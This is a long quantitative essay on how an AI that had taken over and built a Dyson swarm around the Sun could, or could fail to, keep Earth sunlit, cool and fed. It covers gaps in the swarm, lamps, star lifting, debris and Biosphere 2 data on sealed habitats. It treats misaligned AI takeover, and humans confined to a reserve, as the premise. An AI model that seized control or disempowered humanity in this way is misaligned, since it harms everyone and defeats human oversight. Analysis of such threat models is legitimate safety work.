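*Eternity in six hours* may be too optimistic about how fast Mercury could be taken apart. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, points out that the power sent to the planet would also heat it, and that most of its rock melts at around 2,000 K. At that temperature Mercury can radiate about 7 × 10¹⁹ W. If taking the planet apart produced as much waste heat as useful work, the job would take more than 800 years. Daylight would then fade by about a tenth of a percent a year.

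But the swarm may not need a whole planet. The post suggests thinner collectors, and Armstrong and Sandberg themselves expect the mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Iron film of that thickness weighs 8 grams per square metre, so surrounding the Sun with it would take only a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Lifting that much at the same temperature would take about a year and a half. Struts and engines would add mass, but the asteroid belt alone holds about seven times the mass of the film. Heat on Mercury is therefore a weak reason to expect the Earth to stay sunlit.

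### How large the gap must be

If the Sun were a point, the gap that lets sunlight reach the Earth would take up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere of collectors, the same as the Earth's share of sunlight. As the Earth orbited, the gap would sweep out a ring covering about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere in a year.

But the Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, which makes the gap much larger. Straight lines from every point on the Sun's disc to every point on the Earth fill a tunnel that narrows from the Sun's width to the Earth's. A collector anywhere in that tunnel hides part of the Sun from somewhere on Earth.

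Let S be the Sun's radius, E the Earth's radius, r the collectors' distance from the Sun and d the Earth's. The tunnel narrows steadily, so its radius at the collectors is

h = S(1 − r/d) + E(r/d).

At Mercury's distance r/d is 0.387, which gives

h = 6.96 × 10⁸ × 0.613 + 6.37 × 10⁶ × 0.387 ≈ 4.3 × 10⁸ m.

This is 430,000 kilometres, slightly more than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. The gap's share of the sphere is

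πh² / 4πr² = (h / 2r)² ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵,

and the ring it sweeps out in a year, which is 2h wide and 2πr long, covers

(2h × 2πr) / 4πr² = h / r ≈ 0.0074, or about 0.7% of the sphere.

*Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025), a study of how such swarms break down, gives a similar formula for observers at other stars. They would see a collector cross the Sun from anywhere in a band with a half-width of S/r, or 1.2% at Mercury's distance. The Earth's band is narrower because the Earth is much closer to the collectors.

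A gap sized as if the Sun were a point would be only about 2,500 kilometres in radius. Someone on Earth would see a thirty-thousandth of the Sun's disc through it, and noon would be about as bright as a dozen full moons.

The gap shrinks quickly as the collectors move closer to the Earth:

| Collectors' distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Radius of the gap (km) | Share of the sphere | Share swept in a year |
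|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 630,000 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2% |
| 0.39 (Mercury) | 430,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% |
| 0.72 (Venus) | 200,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 13,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.009% |

In Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault's $170 billion fortune, leaving a gap at Mercury's distance would be like asking for about $2.3 million, rather than $77. Leaving the whole ring empty would be like asking for about $1.3 billion, which is still less than 1% of the fortune.

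Even losing the ring would hardly matter to an AI that wanted to expand beyond the solar system. In the slowest of Armstrong and Sandberg's main launch plans, a complete swarm needs six hours to power the launch of probes to every galaxy they can reach. Losing 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the power would add 0.3 seconds, and losing the ring would add less than three minutes. But an AI that wanted only the Sun's energy would be giving up a share of it thousands of times larger than a billionth.

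### Why the ring cannot simply stay empty

Every collector in free orbit around the Sun must pass through the ring at some point, so the rule can't simply be that collectors never enter it. The plane of every such orbit passes through the Sun's centre, as does the plane of the Earth's orbit, so the two planes either coincide or cross along a line. A collector on a tilted orbit therefore crosses the Earth's plane twice on every trip, and one on an untilted orbit stays in that plane all the time. Orbits can leave permanent holes over the Sun's north and south poles, but the Earth's orbit doesn't pass over either pole.

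The AI could instead keep only the moving gap clear. At Mercury's distance, a collector whose orbit is at right angles to the Earth's crosses the ring about eight times a year, taking about five hours each time. It blocks the Earth's sunlight only if it crosses at the gap, which happens about once in 400 crossings, or once every 50 years. A collector in the Earth's orbital plane would pass through the gap every 116 days.

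For those few hours the collector could turn edge-on to the Earth. It would then collect almost nothing, but the loss averaged over the swarm would be the same 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ as for an empty gap. Light pressure on a tilted collector could provide some of the steering without fuel.

The AI could also time the collectors' orbits. A collector that circles the Sun exactly four times a year, slightly farther out than Mercury, repeats the same positions relative to the Earth every year. If it misses the gap throughout the first year, it will keep missing it as long as the AI corrects for small disturbances. About 2% of the possible starting positions on steep orbits lead through the gap, so the AI would leave those empty.

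This works less well for a whole swarm. Circular orbits of the same size around the Sun all cross one another, so collectors that all orbit four times a year also need careful timing to avoid crashes. Lacki suggests avoiding the need for this timing with nested orbits of slightly different sizes, with the tilt changing gradually from one to the next. But those orbits take different amounts of time to complete, so most would fall out of step with the Earth. A dense swarm would probably still have to turn its collectors edge-on.

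Statites, collectors light enough for sunlight to hold them up, could hover without orbiting and so leave the ring empty. Lacki's figures imply that they must weigh less than a gram per square metre, about a five-thousandth of the weight in Armstrong and Sandberg's design. They also need a nearly perfect balance between light and gravity. The Sun slowly brightens with age, and Lacki estimates that this alone would clear away a swarm of statites within about 100,000 years if they did not adjust.

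### Catching the light that misses the Earth

Most of the light that passes through the gap would miss the Earth. With collectors at Mercury's distance, about 5 × 10²¹ W would come through, and the Earth would catch only one part in 30,000. The rest would spread over a patch about 2.2 million kilometres in radius at the Earth's orbit.

An AI could catch nearly all of this light with a second group of collectors just beyond the Earth. These would be behind the planet as seen from the Sun, so they could not shade it, and they would miss only the light that the Earth itself blocks. The AI's loss would then fall to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, the figure in MIRI's essay.

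The AI would need little extra hardware if that hardware kept pace with the Earth. The patch has about 0.04% of the main swarm's area, and an object near the Earth's orbit can stay close to the planet by circling the Sun once a year, with some steering. Collectors at Mars's distance would take almost two years to orbit the Sun. The patch would sweep past them, so catching it would take a complete ring of collectors with about a quarter of the inner swarm's area.

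The light in the patch would be about a quarter as strong as ordinary sunlight at the Earth's distance, and less than a twentieth as strong as at Mercury's distance, so an AI would probably build these collectors last. Until then, sparing the Earth's daylight would take the full 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

### Collectors beyond the Earth, mirrors and lamps

A swarm built entirely outside the Earth's orbit would need no gap to let sunlight reach the Earth. The shell that Dyson described in 1960 would be built from Jupiter's material and surround the Sun and the inner planets, according to Jack Smith's *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021). Smith himself proposes putting billions of satellites around Mars, because Mars is cooler than Mercury and easier for spacecraft from Earth to reach.

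Collectors farther from the Sun need more material because sunlight weakens with the square of distance. A satellite at Mars needs about 15 times the area of one at Mercury to collect the same power. Smith gives the ratio as 23 because the calculation puts Mars 1.88 times as far from the Sun as Earth, but 1.88 is the length of Mars's year in Earth years. The correct distance is 1.52 times Earth's.

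Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that a sphere of solar cells would let life on Earth continue only if it extended beyond Earth's orbit. Peters proposes a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K. It would use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40% of Mercury's mass. An AI that cared strongly about people might accept this design, but one that cared only slightly could get far more power by placing the same material close to the Sun.

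A solid shell with a hole in it is not a realistic alternative. Wright shows that the Sun's gravity would exert no net pull on a complete shell, so it would drift into the Sun unless engines constantly kept it centred. The shell would also tend to buckle.

Mirrors could send sunlight to the Earth by another route, for example through a hole in the collectors over one of the Sun's poles. No arrangement of mirrors can make the Sun's surface look brighter than it is, so mirrors that provided full daylight would have to fill at least as much of the sky as the Sun does. At the Moon's distance, a mirror would have to be at least as wide as the Moon.

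A more flexible option would be for an AI to collect all the sunlight and light the Earth with lamps in space. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) discusses a similar idea, in which people live on the permanently shaded outside of a sphere, with artificial lighting or pipes that carry light through from the inside. Either could create day and night.

Suppose the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as power and the lamps turn half of that into light. Replacing all the Earth's sunlight would then take

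1.7 × 10¹⁷ W × 3 × 2 ≈ 10¹⁸ W,

or 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. This is six times the light the Earth receives, but about five thousand times less than the AI would lose through a gap at Mercury's distance with nothing behind it. An AI with a complete swarm might therefore prefer lamps. They would be an enormous project by human standards, since they would need about 18,000 times as much power as people use today, and the Earth would depend on them every day.

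### Plants and food without sunlight

Photosynthesis stops almost as soon as the light does. Warm collectors would still radiate infrared towards the Earth, but its photons would have too little energy to drive photosynthesis. People could therefore lose nearly all their food even if the Earth stayed warm enough to live on.

Crop losses would begin before full darkness. Harvests fall roughly in line with the light because, although a leaf in bright sun often has more light than it can use, the lower leaves in a field are shaded. On the timetable above, crops would lose perhaps 5% of their yield three years before the swarm was complete and over 30% one year before, even without any change in temperature. At around 1% of full sunlight, a typical leaf makes only about as much sugar as it burns to stay alive. Crops would fail well before the light fell that low because they also have to grow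 roots and seeds.

In complete darkness, microscopic algae in the sea would stop growing within days, and the animals that feed on them would soon begin to starve. Most crops would die within weeks. Large trees could live for months or longer on stored sugar.

People would run out of food long before they ran out of air. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of oxygen, and the decay of every living thing would use less than 1% of it. World grain stocks equal about a third of a year's use, and could feed everyone for roughly six months if people ate all the grain instead of feeding some to animals.

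Keeping people fed would take far less light than keeping the biosphere alive. Human bodies use about 8 × 10¹¹ W. If crops turned 1% of lamplight into food and the lamps were 50% efficient, feeding everyone would take about

8 × 10¹¹ W ÷ 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ W.

This is around eight times humanity's present energy use, but less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. An AI that cared only about human survival could grow crops under lamps and let the forests and oceans go dark. Someone would have to build the farms before food stocks ran out, and people who had lost control of industry might be unable to build them.

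### Why the gap needs constant upkeep

A gap in a swarm has to move with the Earth, so collectors keep entering it. At Mercury's distance the gap travels at about 11 kilometres per second, while the collectors orbit at 48. If each collector had an area of one square kilometre, a swarm that covered the whole sphere would have to turn about 40 million of them edge-on every second as they entered the gap, and turn others back at the same rate as they left.

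Collectors that stopped responding would still drift through the gap. If 1% of the swarm failed and nobody removed it, the Earth could lose up to 1% of its sunlight. At a failure rate of 0.1% a year, the loss could reach 10% in a century. The AI would therefore have to keep repairing or removing failed collectors for as long as people needed the Sun, even if those collectors no longer produced anything for it.

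Sunlight would disturb the collectors' orbits. Lacki's formula implies that light pressure could substantially change the orbit of one of Armstrong and Sandberg's half-millimetre-thick collectors in about 200 years, if it always pushed in the most disruptive direction. For a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, this would take only about five months. Thin collectors are easier to steer with sunlight, but they also drift off course much sooner when the steering stops.

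The planets pull on the collectors too. According to Lacki, Jupiter and Saturn would disrupt an unguided swarm within a few million years. Steeply tilted orbits are the most vulnerable, because Jupiter's pull can stretch them until they cross the others. Circular orbits tilted by less than about 39° are safer, so a swarm designed to last might leave the Sun's poles uncovered. The collectors would then be concentrated in the band around the Sun that includes Earth's orbit, where the AI would have to work hardest to keep the gap clear.

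Collisions could destroy the gap much sooner. Lacki calculates that in a full swarm on random orbits, each collector would hit another within about a year. The fragments would then break up other collectors, and at the Earth's distance from the Sun this chain of collisions could grind down the swarm in a few days. A well-ordered swarm would last longer, but one dense enough to catch most of the Sun's light would probably have crossing orbits and need constant guidance.

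The wreckage would spread into the gap. Breaking a collector into small pieces also increases the area its material can shade, so the debris could block more of the sunlight reaching Earth than the working swarm did. Light pressure would eventually push the finest dust out of the solar system, but people would need enough food to last until the sky cleared.

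## Earth's temperature among the collectors, and changes to the Sun itself

Wright (2023) notes in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that a Dyson swarm of solar collectors storing its star's output would soon hold enough energy to tear itself apart. The swarm therefore has to radiate all of this energy away as waste heat, unless the energy leaves in another form, such as a radio beam.

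Wright gives the temperature of a complete swarm that radiates only outwards. With the Sun's surface at 5,772 K, its radius S and the collectors at distance r, it is

T = 5,772 × √(S / r) ≈ 633 K at Mercury's distance.

At that temperature the collectors give off plenty of infrared but almost no visible light.

### Whether the Earth would freeze

Soares wrote that the biosphere would freeze if the AI left no gap in the swarm. In the essay that compares an AI to Arnault, Yudkowsky describes the gap as giving the Earth light "not transformed to infrared", which implies that infrared would reach the Earth even without a gap. Whether the Earth froze would depend on how much infrared arrived.

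If the swarm used all its energy where it collected it and radiated the heat evenly, the Earth would receive about 4% more power than it does from sunlight today. The increase arises because the swarm is wide enough to warm slightly more than half of the globe at once. The Earth would also absorb nearly all of this infrared, whereas it reflects 30% of sunlight. But the AI could send some of the energy elsewhere, such as by launching probes or, as Dai (1997) suggested in *PHYS*, by storing it as antimatter.

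| What the swarm does with the Sun's energy | Infrared at Earth, compared with today's sunlight | Earth's effective temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all of it locally and radiates evenly | 104% | 281 K (8 °C) |
| Sends a third away as useful energy | 69% | 254 K (−19 °C) |
| Sends away as much as thermodynamics allows | 5% | 135 K (−138 °C) |
| Radiates nothing towards Earth | 0% | about 36 K (−237 °C) |

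Earth's surface is now about 32 degrees warmer than its effective temperature because sunlight reaches the ground and greenhouse gases slow the heat's escape. The same gases would absorb much of the incoming infrared high in the atmosphere, so the surface would stay closer to the temperatures in the table.

In the first case, the Earth would be dark but not frozen, with an average temperature a little lower than today's. In the second, the seas would probably freeze over. The third uses Wright's limit for a perfectly efficient swarm at Mercury's distance, which still has to shed 5% of its energy as heat. Even with no heat from the swarm, heat leaking from the Earth's interior would keep the surface at about 36 K, compared with 3 K in deep space.

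### Daylight and infrared together

A gap in the swarm would restore the Earth's daylight without removing the infrared. The gap takes up only about a hundred-thousandth of the sphere, while the outer faces of 31% of the collectors are visible from Earth. The Earth would therefore absorb 70% of ordinary sunlight plus 104% of the same amount in infrared, and its effective temperature would be

255 × ((0.70 + 1.04) / 0.70)^¼ ≈ 320 K,

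which is 65 degrees higher than today.

*What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, a question on LessWrong, came from someone wondering what would happen to the Earth if a moderately "nice" AI left it alone and turned the rest of the solar system into a swarm. If the AI only kept the path of sunlight to the Earth clear, the swarm's infrared would heat the planet enough to kill people. An AI with slight concern for people would therefore also have to keep most of that infrared away from the Earth.

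### Peters's sphere of solar cells

A swarm beyond the Earth's orbit does not block the Earth's sunlight, but its inner faces radiate heat back towards the Sun and warm everything inside. Peters calculated this effect for a sphere of solar cells by finding the temperature at which every part emits as much energy as it absorbs. According to pv magazine, the cells absorb only part of the light that reaches them, and a black layer on the outside helps them shed heat. A complete sphere at the Earth's distance would reach about 400 K, and its cells could turn at most 25% of the light into electricity. A larger sphere would be cooler and more efficient, but it would need far more material.

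Reports on the paper all give 140 K as the amount a complete swarm would warm the Earth, but they place the swarm in different locations. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* places it outside the Earth's orbit. Project Dyson's *New Scientific Research Shapes Our Dyson Swarm Strategy* (2026) places it inside, and Shaikh, in *Kardashev’s Curse*, writes only that it is "near" the orbit.

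A simple energy balance supports Universe Today. Suppose that both the Earth and the collectors are black, so that they absorb everything that reaches them. With no swarm, this black Earth would be at 278 K. Outside the Earth's orbit, a complete swarm at distance r surrounds the planet with infrared, and the Earth's temperature becomes

T = 278 × (1 + 4d² / r²)^¼,

where d is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The 1 stands for direct sunlight and the other term for the swarm's infrared. Inside the orbit, the swarm replaces the sunlight and covers only part of the sky.

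| Distance of a complete swarm (Earth = 1) | Daylight without a gap | Temperature of a black Earth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (Mercury) | No | 281 K | +3 K |
| 0.72 (Venus) | No | 290 K | +12 K |
| Just inside 1 | No | 331 K | +53 K |
| Just outside 1 | Yes | 416 K | +138 K |
| 2.13 | Yes | 326 K | +48 K |
| 5.2 (Jupiter) | Yes | 288 K | +10 K |

Only a swarm just outside the Earth's orbit comes close to 140 K. A complete swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would still be disastrous, so pv magazine's closing claim that a sphere beyond the Earth's orbit would not endanger life is too reassuring. Peters writes in the abstract that such a structure would warm the Earth enough to require planetary temperature control.

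Peters's partial sphere, which would warm the Earth by less than 3 K, covers only 22% of a full sphere at 2.13 AU. Its silicon would form a layer 0.2 millimetres thick over the covered area, about as thick as an ordinary solar cell. If the collectors were black on both sides, the same energy balance would give about 7 K of warming. Peters's lower figure probably depends on the panels radiating most of their heat outwards.

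### Where an AI would put its collectors

An AI would probably not put its swarm where Peters does. Wright finds that as long as there is too little material to catch most of a star's light, each piece does the most work as close to the star as it can survive, because the stronger light there outweighs the lower efficiency of a hot machine.

Even with plenty of material, moving the swarm farther from the Sun gains little. A swarm at the Earth's distance could in principle turn 95% of the sunlight into useful work. Halving the 5% that is wasted would take 16 times as much material, and doubling the material in a swarm built for computing would make it only about 20% faster.

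A hot swarm close to the Sun would add little to the Earth's temperature if its heat replaced the sunlight, but it would block daylight. How much it blocked would depend on its purpose. Wright considers collectors on random orbits, which sometimes shade one another. The best arrangement for computing lets through about 13% of the sunlight, roughly what reaches the ground under heavy cloud, while the best arrangement for most other work lets through about 0.2%.

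Computers also work more efficiently when they are cold. In *cold compute farm*, Koberlein describes a "Slysh halo", a wide cloud of computers far from their star, and notes that an ideal computer at 10 K can do 30 times as much computation with the same energy as one at 300 K. A halo like this would suit people well because it would neither shade the Earth nor noticeably warm it. But to run at 10 K on the Sun's whole output, it would have to be about 1,500 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Its radiators would also need 30⁴, or 810,000, times the area of radiators at 300 K, so an AI short of material would build close to the Sun first.

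The AI might later add outer layers of collectors that run on the waste heat of the inner ones. Wright finds that these layers do not help an ideal computer but do help with less efficient work. In one of Wright's examples, five nested shells have temperatures of 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K. The 300 K shell would lie about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth does. If that shell radiated inwards as well as outwards, the Earth would reach about 345 K (72 °C).

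### Keeping the swarm's heat off the Earth

A smaller swarm would keep the Earth from overheating but would deprive the AI of most of the Sun's energy. If collectors at Mercury's distance radiated evenly and the Earth kept full daylight, they could cover only about 3% of the sphere around the Sun without raising the Earth's effective temperature by more than 3 K. The AI would forgo about 97% of the Sun's light to protect a planet that receives half a billionth of the total.

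The AI could instead direct the collectors' heat away from the Earth. A flat radiator emits nothing along its own plane, so collectors could hold their radiators edge-on to the Earth. To keep the warming below 1 K, the 31% of collectors in view of the Earth would have to send about 99% of their heat in other directions. They would need extra radiators and constant steering, but they could keep collecting sunlight.

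Shielding the Earth might be simpler. A disc of reflective film about 630,000 kilometres in radius, placed 1.5 million kilometres sunward of the planet, could block the infrared from the entire swarm. A hole 13,000 kilometres in radius at its centre would let the Sun's direct light through. Made of iron a hundredth of a millimetre thick, the film would weigh about 10¹⁷ kilograms, less than a millionth of the mass in Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm. If it reflected 95% of the infrared, it would absorb the rest and radiate half of that towards the Earth, warming the planet by about 2 K. A second layer could reduce this warming. The film would need steering, because light pressure and the planets' gravity would push it off course.

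For a swarm outside the Earth's orbit, shiny inner faces would help only if the swarm had large gaps. Inside a complete sphere, infrared would bounce around until it was as intense as if the faces were black. Wright describes a way to avoid this with optical circulators, which send returning light down a different path from the one it arrived by. With these, each collector could take in sunlight and release its heat only outwards. Physicists have proposed ways to harvest energy with circulators, but nobody has built such a system on the scale of a swarm.

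A sunshade could offset a few degrees of warming. Daily Baltic's *Scientists outline satellite sunshade to cool Earth* (2026) reports a proposal from the non-profit Planetary Sunshade Institute for more than 5,000 satellites, each 40 kilometres wide. Together they would weigh about 70 million tonnes, block 1% of sunlight and cool the Earth by one degree. Three times as many would offset the warming from Peters's partial sphere while blocking 3% of sunlight. No sunshade could protect the Earth from a complete sphere just outside its orbit, because the sphere's infrared radiation alone would heat the planet to nearly 400 K.

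The AI could also let infrared from an inner swarm heat the Earth and supply only the light that crops need. Photosynthesis uses visible light, which carries a little under half of the Sun's energy. Lamps giving a fifth of the power of ordinary sunlight, all at wavelengths that plants can use, would provide nearly half the usual useful light. The Earth's effective temperature would then be about 290 K, or 17 °C. At the lamp efficiency assumed earlier, the lamps would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ W, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. An AI that wanted to use very little energy might prefer this option, though people would live under an artificial sky and the weather could change greatly.

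### Taking matter from the Sun

An ordinary swarm would hardly change the Sun itself. AAS Nova's *Searching for Megastructures* (2021) reports Huston and Wright's calculations of how a star changes when a swarm sends some of its energy back. The swarm would have to be much hotter than 1,000 K to slightly change the output of even a small star.

*Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (2022) considers a mirrored shell that would instead return all the Sun's light to it. The Sun would swell, its centre would cool, and it would burn its fuel much more slowly. An AI that wanted to save hydrogen for the distant future might choose to build such a shell, but one inside the Earth's orbit would leave the planet with neither light nor infrared.

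Star lifting would change both the Sun's brightness and the Earth's orbit. The brightness of a Sun-like star varies roughly with the fourth power of its mass M. If the removed material left the solar system slowly, the Earth would drift outwards in proportion to 1/M, and sunlight weakens with the square of distance. The sunlight at Earth would therefore vary as

M⁴ × M² = M⁶.

| Share of the Sun removed | Change in sunlight at Earth | Change in effective temperature | Longer year |
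|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.6% | −0.4 K | 0.7 days |
| 1% | −6% | −4 K | 7 days |
| 5% | −26% | −19 K | 40 days |
| 10% | −47% | −37 K | 86 days |

These figures describe the Sun after it has settled, which could take millions of years, and its brightness might change differently before then. If the AI kept the material in a swarm inside the Earth's orbit, the total mass pulling on the Earth would stay the same, so the orbit would hardly move and the Earth would be affected only by the dimming. Small removals could help people in the very long run, because the Sun brightens by about 1% every 100 million years and removing less than 0.2% of its mass would offset that.

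The Sun's gravity makes star lifting slow. Lifting a kilogram from its surface takes 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules, 3,000 times as much as lifting one from the Earth. Even with the Sun's entire output, removing 0.1% of its mass would take about 30,000 years and removing 1% about 300,000. For a rough total, astronomers can treat the Sun as a ball of gas with a dense centre, whose binding energy is

3GM² / 2S ≈ 5.7 × 10⁴¹ joules,

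where G is the gravitational constant. The Sun's own heat already supplies half of this, and the other half equals about 24 million years of sunlight.

An AI could remove material from the Sun faster by fusing some of the hydrogen it lifted. A kilogram of hydrogen releases about 6 × 10¹⁴ joules when it fuses into helium, enough to lift some 3,000 kilograms if no energy is wasted. But dismantling the Sun in 10,000 years would take about 2,400 times the Sun's present power output. If just 1% of that power became heat and spread evenly, the Earth would reach about 340 °C. Rapid star lifting could therefore make the Earth uninhabitable long before the Sun ran short of material.

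Once the Sun was gone, a gap in the swarm would be useless and people would depend on lamps. Powering them would take very little of the material the AI had removed from the Sun. Replacing all the Earth's sunlight would need about 10¹⁸ W at the efficiencies used earlier. Fusion could supply that for a billion years from 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of hydrogen, less than a thousandth of the Moon's mass. An AI with slight concern for humanity could easily set that much aside, but it would also have to keep the lamps working.

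### Debris, the Moon and Jupiter

Taking planets apart would be risky for the Earth even if the finished swarm did not affect it. A kilogram of dust with grains a thousandth of a millimetre across can block about 500 square metres of sunlight. If just 0.025% of Mercury's mass escaped as dust that fine, it could cover a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. Sunlight would gradually slow the dust until it spiralled into the Sun, but this would take more than a century.

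Larger pieces would be hard to contain. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), which discusses Lacki's work on abandoned swarms, notes that collectors covering every direction must move relative to one another at speeds comparable to their orbital velocity. Orbital velocity at Mercury's distance is about 48 kilometres per second, so a collision there could release more than 200 times the energy of the same weight of TNT.

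The Moon is the most dangerous place to dig because it is close to Earth. A kilogram of rock falling to Earth from that distance releases about 63 megajoules. If one part in 120 million of the Moon's mass fell to Earth each year, the heat would equal 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, the same as the limit on industry considered earlier. The impacts would do much more harm than the heat.

Without the Moon, tides would average less than half their present height. The Earth's tilt would also become less stable, though over a very long time. Jacques Laskar and colleagues calculated in 1993 that it could range from 0° to about 85°, but long simulations by Jack Lissauer and colleagues in 2012 showed much smaller swings over hundreds of millions of years. People would have to adapt to the weaker tides immediately, but an AI still looking after the Earth would have plenty of time to deal with the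 tilt.

Jupiter would take much longer to dismantle. Dyson's 1960 paper estimated that this would take as much energy as the Sun emits in about 800 years, according to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*. In simulations that Jonathan Horner and Barrie Jones published in 2008, more asteroids hit the Earth when Jupiter had about a fifth of its real mass than when it had its full mass or was absent. An AI that stopped partway through dismantling Jupiter could therefore leave the Earth in more danger than one that finished, unless it also cleared or steered the asteroids.

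## What human life on a reserve would involve

If an AI kept the Earth cool, sunlit and safe from debris, natural processes would provide most of the other things people need. Rain would still fall, plants would still release oxygen, and farmers could keep using the roughly 48 million square kilometres they use now, a third of it for crops and the rest for grazing. Once solar collectors surrounded the Sun, people would also need the AI to keep a gap in them clear so that sunlight could reach the Earth.

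People on the reserve would need industry too. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that factory-made nitrogen fertilizer feeds nearly half of humanity. If the AI shut those factories or used them for something else, harvests would fall within a season or two, even if sunlight stayed normal.

With the solar system as a reserve, people would have more energy than they could use for a very long time. The Sun's output divided among 8 billion people is about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts each, or 2,500 times what all of humanity uses today. But people could collect it only with machines in space, which they would have to build themselves or get from the AI.

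### Sharing the planet with industry

A reserve on part of the Earth would share its air, oceans and climate with the AI's industry. National parks already have a similar problem. Glacier National Park in Montana had about 150 glaciers in the mid-nineteenth century, but warming that came from outside its borders had reduced the number to 26 by 2015. The people of a regional reserve could manage their own forests and rivers well and still lose their rain because of a change in the ocean.

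They might also be short of land. If the AI left them a tenth of the Earth's land, about 15 million square kilometres, and 8 billion people lived there, each would have 1,900 square metres. That is slightly less than today's cropland per person, with nothing left over for pasture, forests or cities. *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (Centauri Dreams, 2025) quotes the planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth's figure of 3 to 10 hectares for the land that supports one person in an industrialized country, which is 16 to 50 times as much. Much of that land is forest to absorb carbon dioxide from fuel, so people with clean power would need far less. There might also be fewer people, since Greenblatt expects about half of humanity to die if a misaligned AI takes over.

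People can grow food on much less land than they use now, but it takes a lot of work. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Arizona desert, which also shows what living in a sealed habitat would be like.

### Two years in Biosphere 2

On 26 September 1991, eight people shut themselves inside Biosphere 2, a 1.27-hectare glass and steel building, and stayed for two years. It held a farm, living quarters, and a small rainforest, savanna, desert, marsh and ocean. The builders wanted to study how ecosystems work and to prepare for settlements in space, so the crew had to recycle their air, water and waste and grow their own food. Sunlight came in through the glass, and a separate energy centre supplied electricity, heating and cooling.

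*Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* (Dempster, 2008) explains how engineers kept the air inside Biosphere 2. A steel liner sealed the ground, and two expandable chambers called "lungs" let the air swell and shrink with the weather, so that pressure did not force it out through cracks. The building lost less than 10% of its air a year. Together, the flaws in its 80 kilometres of caulked joints and 16 kilometres of welds leaked about as much as a single hole 19 millimetres wide.

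Because so little air got in, a fall in oxygen became noticeable. Oxygen dropped from 20.9% of the air to about 14.4% in 16 months, which at the building's altitude left the crew with as little as at about 4,000 metres. Microbes in the rich soil were using oxygen faster than the plants released it. They turned it into carbon dioxide, and bare concrete absorbed much of that, so the missing oxygen was hard to trace. The managers had to pump in oxygen from outside. This raised the level to about 19.5%, but it had fallen to 18.3% by the end of the mission, according to Allen and Nelson (1999) in *Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one (1991–1993)*.

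Dempster calculates that a leak of just 1% a day would have hidden the decline in oxygen, because fresh air would have replaced what was lost. A shelter on an Earth with breathable air could therefore open its vents. People would need a sealed habitat only if the AI had ruined the atmosphere or moved them off the planet, and then nobody could pump in oxygen unless the AI supplied it.

Biosphere 2 was better at producing food than at maintaining its air. Silverstone and Nelson (1996), in *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2*, report that its 2,000-square-metre farm, 250 square metres per person, produced about 80% of the crew's food. The crew ate about 2,200 kilocalories a day per person, mostly sweet potatoes, bananas, grain and vegetables, with a little milk, meat and eggs. All of them lost weight, between 9% and 22% in the first six months, and one man went from 94.5 to 67.5 kilograms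 within a year. The diet was short of vitamins B12 and D, so they took supplements.

Growing, processing and cooking food took about 45% of the crew's time. Mites ruined beans and potatoes, and cockroaches ate the ripening sorghum. The building's frame blocked more than half of the sunlight, and both years were unusually cloudy. A second crew, with added lamps, grew all its own food for six months. At the first crew's yields, 8 billion people could feed themselves from about 2.5 million square kilometres, a sixth of the regional reserve described above, but many of them would have to grow food.

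Allen and Nelson, who helped create Biosphere 2, emphasize that its eight residents came out healthy and that its plant mass had grown by about half. But Joel Cohen and David Tilman wrote in *Science* in 1996 that 19 of the 25 vertebrate species had died out, along with every pollinating insect. A sealed habitat might therefore keep people alive for years while losing most of its other species.

### Smaller habitats

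Later experiments used much less space. In Beijing's Lunar Palace 1, two groups of four people took turns living in a 160-square-metre habitat for a total of 370 days, according to *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support*. The longest single stay was 200 days.

A small habitat holds very little oxygen in reserve. A person breathes in about 0.84 kilograms a day more than they breathe out, which gives the following times for people to use up all the oxygen around them if nothing replaced it:

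| Place | Air per person (m³) | Time to use up the oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 500,000,000 | 500,000 years |
| Biosphere 2 | 25,000 | 20 years |
| Lunar Palace 1 | 125 | 6 weeks |

People in a sealed habitat would be in trouble after losing about a third of their oxygen, which would take two weeks in Lunar Palace 1. In Biosphere 2, the soil used up a third of the oxygen in 16 months, much faster than eight people could have by breathing.

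*Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* makes the same point about small systems in general, which need much more precise control than the Earth because they lack its huge stores of air and water. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that automatic equipment did most of the work of keeping conditions stable in a 180-day Chinese experiment. The crew's daily food still fell from about 2,600 kilocalories in the first month to 2,000 in the fifth.

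An AI could surely run such equipment better than people have, but people in a sealed habitat would depend on the equipment every hour. Allen and Nelson note that if Biosphere 2's cooling had failed on a summer day, the temperature inside could have passed 60 °C within several hours.

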